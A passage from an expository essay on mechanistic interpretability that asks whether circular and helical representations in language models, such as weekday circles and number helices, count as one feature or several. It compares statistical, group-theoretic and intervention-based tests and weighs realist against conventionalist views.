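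h(M(P₁**x**) + M(P₂**x**)) = h(M(P₁**x** + P₂**x**)).

Running the model on each part separately and adding the outputs must give the same answer as running it on both parts together.

Engels and colleagues set this definition aside because it needs a specific set of prompts, so it can't be used to search for unknown features. It also has a logical problem. Suppose two prompts have the answers Monday and Friday, and we build an activation from the P₁ part of the Monday prompt and the P₂ part of the Friday prompt. If both parts are representation spaces, the first must make the answer Monday when everything else comes from the Friday prompt, and the second must make it Friday when everything else comes from the Monday prompt. It would be very strange for a network to behave like this, so almost nothing would count as reducible. Even two unrelated features would count as irreducible if the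 answer depended on both.

Dropping the requirement that each part be a representation space causes the opposite problem. Suppose the model's last step scores each day by an inner product, so that an activation at (x, y) gives Tuesday a score of 0.62x + 0.78y. The contributions of the two axes add up, as they would for any other perpendicular axes. Without the requirement, the weekday circle would therefore be reducible, and so would every other subspace that the model reads linearly.

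### Which parts do the operations keep separate?

Group theory offers a better criterion. A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo, such as moving forward through the week by one to seven days, where moving seven days returns you to the same weekday. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. On the weekday circle, the matrix for "add one day" is a rotation by one-seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees.

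A subspace is invariant if every operation keeps its vectors inside it. The textbook *Representations of finite groups* defines a representation as irreducible if its only invariant subspaces are the whole space and the zero vector. In *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*, Cohen and Welling (2014) proposed using irreducibility to define the separate parts of a learned representation. They borrowed the idea from physics, where it is called Weyl's principle. They argue that it makes no sense to treat two coordinates as separate quantities if an operation mixes them.

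Adding a day moves Monday from (1, 0) to (0.62, 0.78), which is off the horizontal axis. This rotation also moves every other line through the origin, because only a rotation by a multiple of 180 degrees keeps such a line in place. So no single axis can represent "add one day", and the plane is irreducible.

Algebra gives the same result. If the rotation kept a direction on its own line, it would multiply that direction by a real number λ satisfying λ² − 2λ cos θ + 1 = 0, where θ is the angle of rotation. For one-seventh of a turn, λ ≈ 0.62 ± 0.78i. Neither solution is real, so no real direction stays on its own line.

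Over the complex numbers, the plane splits into two one-dimensional parts, x + iy and x − iy. Adding a day multiplies the first by 0.62 + 0.78i and the second by 0.62 − 0.78i. Because activations are real numbers, the two parts are complex conjugates and contain the same information. Cohen and Welling consider this redundancy undesirable and keep the real plane as the unit.

The result also depends on which operations the network performs. Moving to the next season on the square is a quarter-turn, which maps no line through the origin to itself. The square is therefore one unit by this criterion, even though it is two independent bits by the statistical test. If the network instead flips the sign of one coordinate at a time, it swaps spring with summer and autumn with winter, or spring with winter and summer with autumn. Each axis then maps to itself, so the square splits into two parts.

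| Arrangement | Operation | Parts under the group criterion | Statistically separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days on a circle | Next day | One plane | No |
| Four seasons on a square | Next season | One plane | Yes |
| Four seasons on a square | Flip one coordinate | Two lines | Yes |
| Seven days, one-hot | Next day | One line and three planes | No |

In the one-hot code, adding a day moves the single 1 to the next coordinate. This shift leaves unchanged the line on which all seven coordinates are equal, and it rotates three planes by one, two and three sevenths of a turn. Neither the line nor any of the planes represents an individual day, although the mixture test splits the same code into days.

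One advantage of the group criterion is that it doesn't depend on how we measure distance. Stretching the plane turns the circle into an ellipse, but it can't create an invariant line. To apply the criterion, however, we have to know what the network does with the plane, and we can't learn that from the arrangement of the points.

Engels and colleagues claim that, for a task that combines two elements of a finite group, their computational definition matches the standard one, "specifically, reducibility into a tensor product representation". This seems mistaken. Splitting a space into invariant subspaces gives a direct sum, in which the dimensions of the parts add. In a tensor product the dimensions multiply, so two one-dimensional parts would give a line instead of a plane. Their definition also doesn't require the group's operations to map each part to itself.

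Tensor products matter for a different reason. To add two angles a and b, a network can use the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Multiplying the sine or cosine of a by the sine or cosine of b gives four products, which form the tensor product of the two circles. These products split into one plane for a + b and another for a − b. A network that adds angles this way needs both coordinates of each circle, which is a good reason to treat each circle as a unit.

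### Intervening on days and months

Engels and colleagues tested whether language models use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They combined seven days with seven durations to make 49 prompts, and twelve months with twelve durations to make 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
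| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

The researchers then tried to change the day or month that Llama and Mistral were using. At each layer, they reduced the activations at the day's position in the prompt to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that placed the days around a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they replaced the activation's coordinates in the probe's plane with Thursday's point on the circle. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so that the model could not recover the original day from another part of the activation.

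In the early layers, this intervention had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a real Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, especially for weekdays. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final position in the prompt. This is strong evidence that the plane contains the information about the day that the models use.

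They also tested a plane that their dictionary search had found in layer 8 of Mistral without using the task. They measured how far each intervention shifted the model's scores from the original answer to the new one, where a more negative number means a larger shift. The plane from the search scored −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted directly to the task's activations in that layer. When they applied both to layer 6, the plane from the search scored −2.32 and the layer 8 probe scored 0.03, so only the plane from the search worked in both layers.

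In another experiment, the researchers moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral to positions at 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles, including positions that no prompt produces. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. They concluded that Mistral uses the plane as a multidimensional representation, with the day stored in the angle. But seven separate features would produce much the same pattern. If a later layer compares the activation with seven fixed directions and picks the closest, the plane divides into seven wedges, whether or not the model rotates anything.

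These experiments did not test whether each axis works alone. Replacing both coordinates on a map of cities would presumably also change the model's answers, even if latitude and longitude are separate features. A better test would change only the latitude and check whether this affects the model's answers about climate but not those about time zones. For the months, a layer that only distinguishes summer from winter might use a single axis of the circle, while one that finds the next month might need both.

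### Circles without the skill

GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, but its answers to calendar arithmetic questions were no better than guessing.

Ordinary text may be enough to produce such circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces a circle in word-embedding models. At moderate embedding sizes, the circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

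Finding a circle in a model's representations is weak evidence that the model rotates it. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B arranged numbers and months in their characteristic shapes long before it learned to step from one to the next. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every model it examined, but probes for a number's remainder worked in only some of them.

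### One helix or several circles?

Numbers are harder to count than weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as a linear function of a itself and of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call this shape a generalized helix. It consists of a line, which represents the number's size, and four circles with different periods. For example, 37 is seven-tenths of the way around the circle with period 10 and two-fifths of the way around the circle with period 5. The circle with period 2 is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

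To check whether the models use this shape, the researchers replaced the activation for a number with the helix's prediction for a different number and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. The table compares the result at the best layer for each task with the results of replacing the whole activation, its leading principal components, or the circles without the line.

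| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Circles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 6.83 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 6.52 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.85 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 4.34 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect and did better than principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not produce this result, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain it. But the helix did worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

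Under the statistical definition, the helix counts as one feature because its pieces are statistically dependent. The line and the circle with period 100 each determine the number completely, so they share log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits if all 100 numbers are equally common. Of the individual pieces, the even-or-odd coordinate shares the least information with the rest, at 1 bit.

Under the group criterion, we would instead count three circles, an even-or-odd coordinate and a line as separate features. Adding 1 to a number turns each circle by its own angle and moves the point along the line, without mixing any of these pieces. Strictly, the criterion applies only to the circles and the even-or-odd coordinate, because a shift along a line is not a linear map.

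Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by rotating these circles like the hands of several clocks. They found activations at the final position that match the helix for a + b, but could not isolate the steps that turn the helices for a and b into it. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models. These results support the idea that the models use the circles for addition, but do not show whether they use the trigonometric identity.

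### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model rotates its calendar circles, and found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 using its number circles, then converts 14 into February.

The researchers searched for subspaces that controlled the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either input separately. Just after it, those interventions mostly stopped working, but the researchers could change the answer instead, so this MLP does much of the addition. The month circle was present at the position of the month's name, but a probe couldn't reliably find it at the final position until layers 22 to 25. The search didn't show how many dimensions each variable needs, because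 the largest subspace they allowed usually worked best.

The best evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. Copying part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. The sums 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would be the same point on a circle of months, but they produced different numbers in this test.

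The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. It was always right when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger ones. If it were rotating a circle, it should be as accurate when the count passes December as when it passes June.

This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the position of the day's name. Later layers can use that circle to identify the day in the prompt, even if they convert the day to a number before adding. Seven separate directions could work just as well as a circle for that conversion. The result weakens the case for treating the weekday plane as one unit of computation in this model, because the addition doesn't depend on rotating it.

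Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral might use a different method. They also studied only forward steps and did not work out how the model converts the sum back into a month. Their weekday results are less tidy. To predict them, they had to number Monday as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

The same study gives some evidence for counting the number circles separately. The researchers found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that do most of the addition. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each group writes to the circle with the same period, in directions perpendicular to those used by the other groups.

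Switching off just the two neurons for even and odd numbers made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity. So the network handles at least parity separately, even though all parts of the helix describe the same number. It seems reasonable to call the helix one variable stored as several features. This is less certain for the circles with long periods, because the researchers think they missed some of the neurons involved.

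### Do the points in between mean anything?

In the Anthropic update, Olah suggests looking for continuity. This makes sense if we think of a circular feature as made up of rays, each of which behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. If every angle has a meaning, there are infinitely many rays and no reason to single out any of them, so a single multidimensional feature is a more natural description than a list. If only seven angles have a meaning, a list of seven features leaves out much less.

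The shifts that Engels and colleagues saw with "very early" and "very late", and with "morning" and "evening", are weak evidence of continuity. The shifts are small, and unrelated words can also cause them. Engels and colleagues plotted the activations but did not test whether the model used the shifts.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how Llama responds to points between the weekdays by moving the layer 2 activation around the ring in equal steps. The model's output barely changed near each weekday, then changed quickly on the way to the next one. They also measured how strongly small changes to the layer 2 activation affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven weekdays, and it stayed weak outwards along the seven spokes. Earlier work had found that networks tend to be less sensitive around activations that real inputs produce, so these results suggest that the model treats the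 days as seven distinct states.

Part of the effect came from the scores for the weekday names. When the researchers excluded those names from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. In GPT-2 XL, it was clear mainly for movements around the ring.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found smooth changes when they steered along the weekday curve at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes there. By that stage, the activation mostly reflects the model's prediction, so a gradual change may only mean that probability is shifting from one day to the next.

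Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the number helix as continuous because numbers they left out of the fit still landed in the expected places. This shows that the pattern extends to new whole numbers, but not that a point between 36 and 37 has any meaning in the model.

Continuity is useful evidence that a plane doesn't just encode a short list of separate values, but it can't determine whether the plane is one feature. A map of latitude and longitude can be continuous in every direction and still contain two features. Conversely, a network that added days of the week by rotating seven discrete points would have to use both coordinates together, even if the arcs between the points meant nothing.

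### Testing a shape chosen in advance

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare possible shapes directly. The researcher first chooses a shape and calculates how far apart the labelled values should be on it. On a circle, for example, 1 January and 31 December should be close together, while on a line they should be far apart. The method then finds a linear projection of the activations that matches these distances as closely as possible. On activations it hasn't seen, it calculates the stress,

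S = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²,

where the sums run over all pairs of points. A perfect match has a stress of zero.

The researchers tested how well seven shapes, including lines, circles and separate clusters, fitted the way models represent dates. They gave models short texts with three people's birthdays and asked questions about them. For questions such as who was the oldest, the dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt. Clusters fitted best when the question was who was born in a particular season, although the birthdays were the same. So a model can represent the same information as a cycle for one question and as a few categories for another.

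Several shapes often fitted almost equally well, and choosing the best one required repeated tests on resampled data. The method also compares only the shapes that its user supplies. The researchers suggest that a model may hold several equally valid shapes at once.

One experiment tested whether the models use these subspaces by adding noise to the dates' activations in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Noise in a two-dimensional subspace found by the method reduced the model's accuracy. The same noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless that subspace had at least about 100 dimensions. This shows that the subspace found by the method matters, but the noise affected both of its axes at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether they work separately.

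A good fit doesn't guarantee that a model can use the shape either. On one question about dates, the circle fit Qwen2.5-3B better than Llama-3.2-3B, with a stress of about 0.04 compared with about 0.08. But Qwen chose the right person out of three only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Llama was right 81% of the time.

The method can also find a clear two-dimensional shape that most people would count as two features. In one task, each sentence gave a workshop's start date and duration. The researchers supplied both as labels and recovered a flat plane in Llama-3.2-3B, with duration along one axis and start date along the other. They call this a multidimensional manifold, but the fit doesn't show that the two quantities form a single feature.

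In all three models tested, a sphere fitted the activations for cities better than a flat map did, which complicates the standard example of latitude and longitude. In Llama-3.2-3B, the stress was 0.10 for the sphere and 0.15 for the flat map. On a sphere, latitude determines the height along the polar axis, while longitude is an angle around that axis and needs two dimensions. If a network only rotates the cities' representations around the polar axis, the group criterion splits this space into a line and a plane. If it can rotate them around any axis, all three dimensions form one unit.

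## Do the tests find real units or record the analyst's choices?

The same plane can count as one feature or two, depending on how researchers test it. A realist thinks the network determines the correct count, so some of the tests must measure badly. A conventionalist thinks a count only reflects which ways of splitting the plane the researcher allowed. On an intermediate view, a plane can be one unit for some parts of a network and several for others, and both counts are facts about the network. Few interpretability researchers adopt these labels, but their definitions and methods often lean towards one of these views.

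### The case for real units

A realist would say that a part of a representation belongs to the network if it can't be split, every correct analysis finds the same part, and the network uses it as a whole. Each condition guards against a different mistake. A part that can be split might be two unrelated features. If another analysis would draw the part's boundaries differently, those boundaries might come from the method. And if the network never uses the part, it might be a pattern in the training text that appears in the activations without affecting the output.

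Engels and colleagues write in realist terms. They hope researchers will eventually turn a model's circuits into programs they can formally verify, and think this requires the model's "ground truth" variables. The weekday plane from their dictionary search worked in a layer where a fitted probe failed, so they suggest that the dictionary may find more "true" features, or at least more robust ones. They are more cautious about their theory as a whole, saying it is still unclear whether it gives the best description of a model's representations.

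Huang and Hahn also look for "natural" subspaces, which, if they exist, would have a practical advantage over SAE elements. A circuit diagram made of SAE elements changes from one input to the next because different elements are active. Huang and Hahn's subspaces stay fixed, so researchers could in principle use the weights to work out which subspaces an attention head reads from and writes to, and draw one diagram for all inputs. They propose this as future work.

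*Uniqueness* is the hardest condition to check. Theis's theorem guarantees it when the parts are exactly independent and have no Gaussian component, but real activations are rarely exactly independent. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) suggests checking instead whether different architectures find the same patterns, as they should if networks discover real ones. The paper connects this idea with structural realism, the view that successful theories capture the structure of the world even if their account of the objects in it later changes.

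The weekday circle does well by this standard, since it appears in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama models. But these are all transformers trained on similar text, and Karkada and colleagues showed that the statistics of text are enough to produce such circles. Finding the circle in several models is good evidence that it isn't an accident of one network, but much weaker evidence about how many features it contains, because a map made of two features, latitude and longitude, could recur just as reliably.

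### The case for convention

Whether a part splits depends on which factorizations we consider, as it does in arithmetic. The number 5 is prime among the whole numbers. If we also allow i, whose square is −1, then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), so 5 is no longer prime. A conventionalist could say that "unsplittable" always means "unsplittable by the means I allow". A realist could reply that 5 really is prime once we have chosen the whole numbers, and that 3 remains prime even in the larger system.

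Whether a set of activations can be split depends on what kind of split the test allows. The ring splits into independent parts only in polar coordinates. No function splits the seven weekdays into independent parts, but they do split under the exact mixture condition.

Recent surveys support a milder conventionalism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use "feature" to mean neurons, directions, dictionary elements or the components of circuits, and says this ambiguity "reflects genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as "a manipulable manifestation of a concept of interest". By that definition, a researcher interested in the day of the week could find one feature where a researcher interested in individual days finds several.

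But the definition is only partly a matter of convention. Researchers choose the concept, but whether changing the representation changes the model's behaviour depends on the model. If they look for a feature that represents the phase of the moon and no intervention has any effect, the model has no such feature under this definition.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features aren't a unique decomposition of a model's activity and concludes that they are underdetermined as mechanisms. This is a good reason not to treat dictionary elements as the network's own parts, but it doesn't show that the network has none. For example, SAEs may cover the same circle with eight elements or with 24.

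*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks researchers to separate real empirical obstacles from "mere artifacts of explanatory schemes". It also describes how causal abstraction, a framework for relating high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network, can serve different explanatory goals. Two different descriptions can therefore both be correct, and finding several good factorizations is only weak evidence that they are all arbitrary.

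### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, constructed an example in which two different lists of features are both correct. He began by separating three assumptions that researchers often make together:

- Each feature is a single number.
- An inner product with some direction approximately recovers that number.
- The activation vector is the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its number.

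Bushnaq thinks many researchers assume that the third assumption follows from the first two. His example satisfies the first two but violates the third.

Suppose a language model has a feature for each of a thousand animals, only a few of which are active at a time, and stores them all in a 50-dimensional subspace. That subspace also has fifty directions for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Each animal is therefore both its own feature and a combination of the fifty attributes.

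Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attributes, and one of these might infer that a furry animal could trigger allergies. Circuits unrelated to animals might also read the size direction, because the model uses it for houses and economies too.

A version with two attributes and four animals shows the problem. The attributes are relative to an average animal, so they can be negative.

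| Animal | Size | Furriness | Inner product with the bear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Elephant | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Mouse | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Frog | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1 |

One circuit reads the bear direction and passes the result through a ReLU, so it is active only for bears, and it retrieves the fact that bears hibernate. Another circuit reads the size direction and computes whether the animal would fit in a car. When the text mentions a bear, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). We can write this vector as 1 × bear or as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness.

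If we list all the features together, they sum to (1.6, 1.2), twice the actual vector. Halving every value corrects the sum, but then the bear feature has a value of 0.5 while the hibernation circuit reads 1, and size has a value of 0.4 while the other circuit reads 0.8. A diagram based on the halved values would show the hibernation circuit getting half its input from the bear feature and half from the two attributes, although it reads only one direction.

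The statistical test gives a third answer. The four animals form a square, so if they are equally common, the separability index is zero and the plane counts as two features. But the independent axes are 8 degrees away from size and furriness, and neither circuit reads them. One axis separates only large animals from small ones, and the other only furry animals from hairless ones. The table's size and furriness values share 2 bits of mutual information, because no two animals have the same size or the same furriness.

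At full scale, a diagram based on animals makes the model's fact lookup easy to follow but gives a circuit that reads size a thousand small connections. A diagram based on attributes simplifies the size circuit but gives each circuit that reads an animal about fifty connections. Bushnaq concludes that different circuits can divide the same activations differently, even in the same layer. He suggests first breaking a network's weights into simple circuits, then looking at which directions they read and write.

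The example is hypothetical, but Bushnaq expects such cases to be common because language models seem to consist of many circuits, and there is little reason for them to share one set of axes. He calls this a guess. He also guesses that some features have more than one dimension.

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, which Bushnaq co-wrote in January 2025, makes the related argument that methods which look only at activations are likely to find "features of the activations", which help explain how the activations are distributed, rather than "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. In the comments, a reader pointed out that researchers could in principle notice that a subspace splits into two parts without looking at later layers. The reply was that they still wouldn't know whether the model treats it as two parts, with the concession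 that the argument isn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may".

### Replies to the example

One commenter argued that the attributes are the true units and the animals are only combinations of them. The model represents an elephant only by its attributes, so an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes would have identical vectors. In the small version, changing the bear's size from 0.8 to −0.6 gives the vector (−0.6, 0.6). Its inner product is −0.12 with the bear direction and 0.84 with the mouse direction, so later circuits would treat a small bear as a mouse. On this view, listing elephants in a dictionary is the same mistake as listing "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

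Bushnaq replied that the network still has circuits that read the elephant direction, even if we call the attributes the base units. We could just as well call the neurons the base units, since every feature in a layer is a combination of neurons, but this wouldn't help anyone understand the network.

He also argued that the model can represent an unusual elephant, such as a tiny one, if the subspace has enough dimensions. With fifty attributes, an elephant's value on each is typically about 1/√50, or 0.14. Adding a full unit of "tiny" changes the elephant reading by only about that much, for example from 1 to 0.86, so the circuits that store facts about elephants would still respond.

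Bushnaq then offered a variant in which the subspace has 100 dimensions. Fifty hold the attributes, and in the other fifty each animal has a random direction of its own. He thinks the problem remains, but that depends on what the animal circuits read. If they read only an animal's own direction, a dictionary of the fifty attributes and the thousand animal directions would work for every circuit, and its elements would add up to the activation vector. If they read an animal's whole vector, including its attributes, they get a stronger signal, but the problem remains. The example therefore shows that a single dictionary can fail, but we would have to study the circuits of a real model to learn how often it does.

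Another commenter proposed fine-tuning the model on a new fact, such as how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. New circuits might then identify elephants by the old attributes plus the Scrabble score, while an old circuit, such as one for the fact that elephants fear mice, would still use only the old attributes. The two circuits would then use different representations of "elephant". If the model had a separate elephant direction, both representations would still include it.

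Bushnaq answered that this could happen in any model. Fine-tuning might shift an elephant direction slightly to reduce interference with new features, and old circuits might keep reading the old direction. A good tool should then report two similar features. This seems right, but it creates a problem for his own view, because "elephant" becomes a family of slightly different features instead of one exact unit.

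A third suggestion was to choose the features that give the shortest description of each input. A rabbit would be "rabbit", and an especially cute rabbit would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute", which is shorter than a list of fifty attributes or a mixture of other animals. Bushnaq's objection to dictionaries still applies to a description of the activations alone, because its numbers need not match the values the circuits use. He has also said that the usual SAE penalty relates to the description length of activations, which he suspects is the wrong quantity for understanding models.

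### Patterns that shorten a description

The idea that a good description should be short has a precedent in philosophy. Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if using it would make a description shorter than a list of every detail, even if nobody has found that description yet. He called this view a mild, intermediate kind of realism.

His example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots, arranged in alternating black and white squares, with some of the dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the squares takes a few bits, and specifying which dots are flipped takes about 73 more if 1% are flipped, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50%, specifying the flipped dots takes 900 bits, so the pattern has disappeared. Whether a shorter description exists doesn't depend on the observer, but the same data can contain more than one pattern.

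We can apply this to Bushnaq's example by describing the circuits instead of the activations. We assume that ten circuits read each animal and 1,000 circuits read one attribute each, and we count one number per connection.

| Features in the description | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Animals only | 10,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,010,000 |
| Attributes only | 10,000 × 50 + 1,000 = 501,000 |
| Both, plus a table defining each animal by its attributes | 10,000 + 1,000 + 50,000 = 61,000 |

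Listing both kinds of feature gives by far the shortest description because circuits can reuse a definition. Defining "elephant" takes 50 numbers, but each circuit that reads it then needs only one number instead of 50. Ten such circuits therefore take 60 numbers in total instead of 500. If only one circuit reads it, the total is 51 instead of 50, so there is no reason to list the elephant as a separate feature.

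If we describe only the activations and already have a table of the animals' positions, naming the animal gives a shorter description than listing its attributes. Naming one of a thousand equally common animals takes about 10 bits, while giving fifty attributes at 4 bits each takes 200. But using the animals alone gives the longest description of the circuits. This difference supports Bushnaq's suspicion about the usual penalty.

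A shorter description also has to be correct. Llama-3.1-8B adds days using its number circles. Describing it as rotating the weekday circle could replace a table of 49 answers with one rule, but the rule would be wrong.

Description length still leaves some choice to the analyst, because it depends on the language of the description. Manolo Martínez and a co-author base their criterion for real patterns on a form of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when the alternatives differ by hundreds of thousands of numbers but could determine whether a single plane counts as one feature or two.

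*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's idea to grammar, arguing that linguistic structure can be real in a mind or a neural network even if no hard-coded circuit corresponds to it. The philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether such patterns are in the language or in the head. The same question arises for the weekday circle, since the pattern exists in the statistics of text whether or not a model's later layers use it. Millière, another philosopher, is sympathetic to Dennett's account but expects interpretability research to reveal more about how networks solve linguistic tasks. The paper expresses less confidence that this research will clearly identify which algorithms are the real ones.

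### Doubts about a complete list

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also draws on Dennett to argue against what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every variable in a network's computation has its own direction, and people can understand the meaning of each direction on its own. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the whole network. Smith accepts that many such directions exist but doubts that they are enough to describe the whole network.

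One difficulty is that the world may not come divided into simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and "dog" could be a compound of breeds. A longer list of features doesn't solve this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, it has six features, but a large SAE might learn all nine colour-shape combinations, which would hide how the model works.

Smith also points out that a feature may make sense only within the computation that uses it. A counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step, for instance, would have a clear role without corresponding to anything in the input or output. Some knowledge may have no direction at all. If a chess program chooses one move over another after searching 200 moves ahead, the basis for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole, a form of knowledge Dennett calls tacit representation.

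These doubts count more against the hope for a complete catalogue of features than against the tests for multidimensional features, which don't require a feature to have a meaning people can understand. They also support working out what a network does before deciding what its features are. In a later review of the argument, Smith thought it should have been stated more confidently, and described SAEs as useful for exploration rather than for finding a model's true variables.

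### A precedent from perception

Psychologists have faced a similar problem in deciding which dimensions people perceive separately. Following Wendell Garner, they call two dimensions separable if people can attend to one and ignore the other, as with colour and shape, and integral if people can't, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour. According to Soto (2015), people perceive similarity directly when dimensions are integral, and "the notion of dimensions loses meaning".

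Garner's best-known method measures how quickly people sort things. Someone might sort patches of colour by brightness while saturation stays constant, varies with brightness, or varies independently. Lin and Little explain in *Sequential Effects in the Garner Tasks* that when two dimensions are integral, people sort faster if the two vary together and more slowly if the irrelevant one varies independently.

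Blunden and colleagues list other tests. In one, researchers ask people how similar things are and find the distance measure that best fits their answers. Suppose two objects differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on the other. The ordinary, or Euclidean, distance is 5, and the city-block distance, which adds the two differences, is 7. Turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves the Euclidean distance at 5 but changes the city-block distance to 5.7. Euclidean distance fits integral dimensions better, and city-block distance fits separable ones better, so a good city-block fit is evidence that particular axes matter to the perceiver. People also tend to sort integral stimuli by overall similarity and separable stimuli by one dimension at a time.

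Each test can mislead, so it is important to use several. Lin and Little report that much of the slowdown in Garner's task occurs because people respond faster when a stimulus repeats, and repeats are less frequent when an irrelevant dimension varies. Judgements of similarity don't have this flaw. If both kinds of test point to integral dimensions, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of either one.

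For neural networks, an intervention provides this kind of independent support, because it can show that a network processes two coordinates separately even when they depend on each other in the data. The separability and mixture indices don't provide it, because researchers calculate both from the same cloud of points.

Engels and colleagues also use "separable" to describe how often values occur together, while psychologists use it to describe what the perceiver does with them. Experimenters can show people every combination of colour and shape, including ones that are rare elsewhere, so Garner's distinction is closer to the computational test than to the statistical one. But he tests a person as a single perceiver, whereas Bushnaq's example suggests that two circuits in the same network could give different results.

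### Five cases

The table compares three ways of counting. The statistical column uses the two indices rather than the exact definition. The next column follows Huang and Hahn's principle that mutually exclusive values belong to one variable, and the last depends on what later layers do.

| Case | Statistical test | Grouping by exclusive values | Computational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weekdays on a circle | One feature | One variable | One unit if the network rotates the circle; seven if it looks up each day separately |
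| Four seasons on a square | Two features | One variable | One unit if it steps to the next season; two if it flips one coordinate at a time |
| Latitude and longitude | Roughly two features | Two variables, or one if the values are places | Two units if it uses each separately; one if it rotates a globe in every direction |
| One-hot dog breeds | One feature per breed | One variable | One unit per breed if it looks up facts about each; one direction if it only checks for a dog |
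| Round Gaussian cloud | Two features, on any axes | No distinct values to group | Two units if it reads two fixed axes separately; one if it rotates the plane |

Even a single column can give two answers. The four seasons exclude one another, so by Huang and Hahn's principle they should form one variable. But their procedure looks for blocks that share little information, and the square's two coordinates share none, so it would probably leave them in separate blocks. For latitude and longitude, the answer depends on what we list as values. Places such as Paris and Rome exclude each other, which suggests one variable, but a latitude doesn't exclude a longitude, which suggests two.

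These disagreements don't refute realism, because the columns measure different things. They measure how values are distributed, which values can occur together, and what the network does with them. But a realist has to say which of these makes something a unit. If a unit must meet all three criteria, very little qualifies so far. The weekday circle is the best candidate, but it fails in Llama-3.1-8B's calendar arithmetic.

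Conventionalism explains the first two columns fairly well, since those results can change with the analyst's choice of inputs, axes or list of values. It explains the last column less well, because choosing to study the circuit that steps through the seasons or the one that flips a coordinate doesn't affect which of them the network contains.

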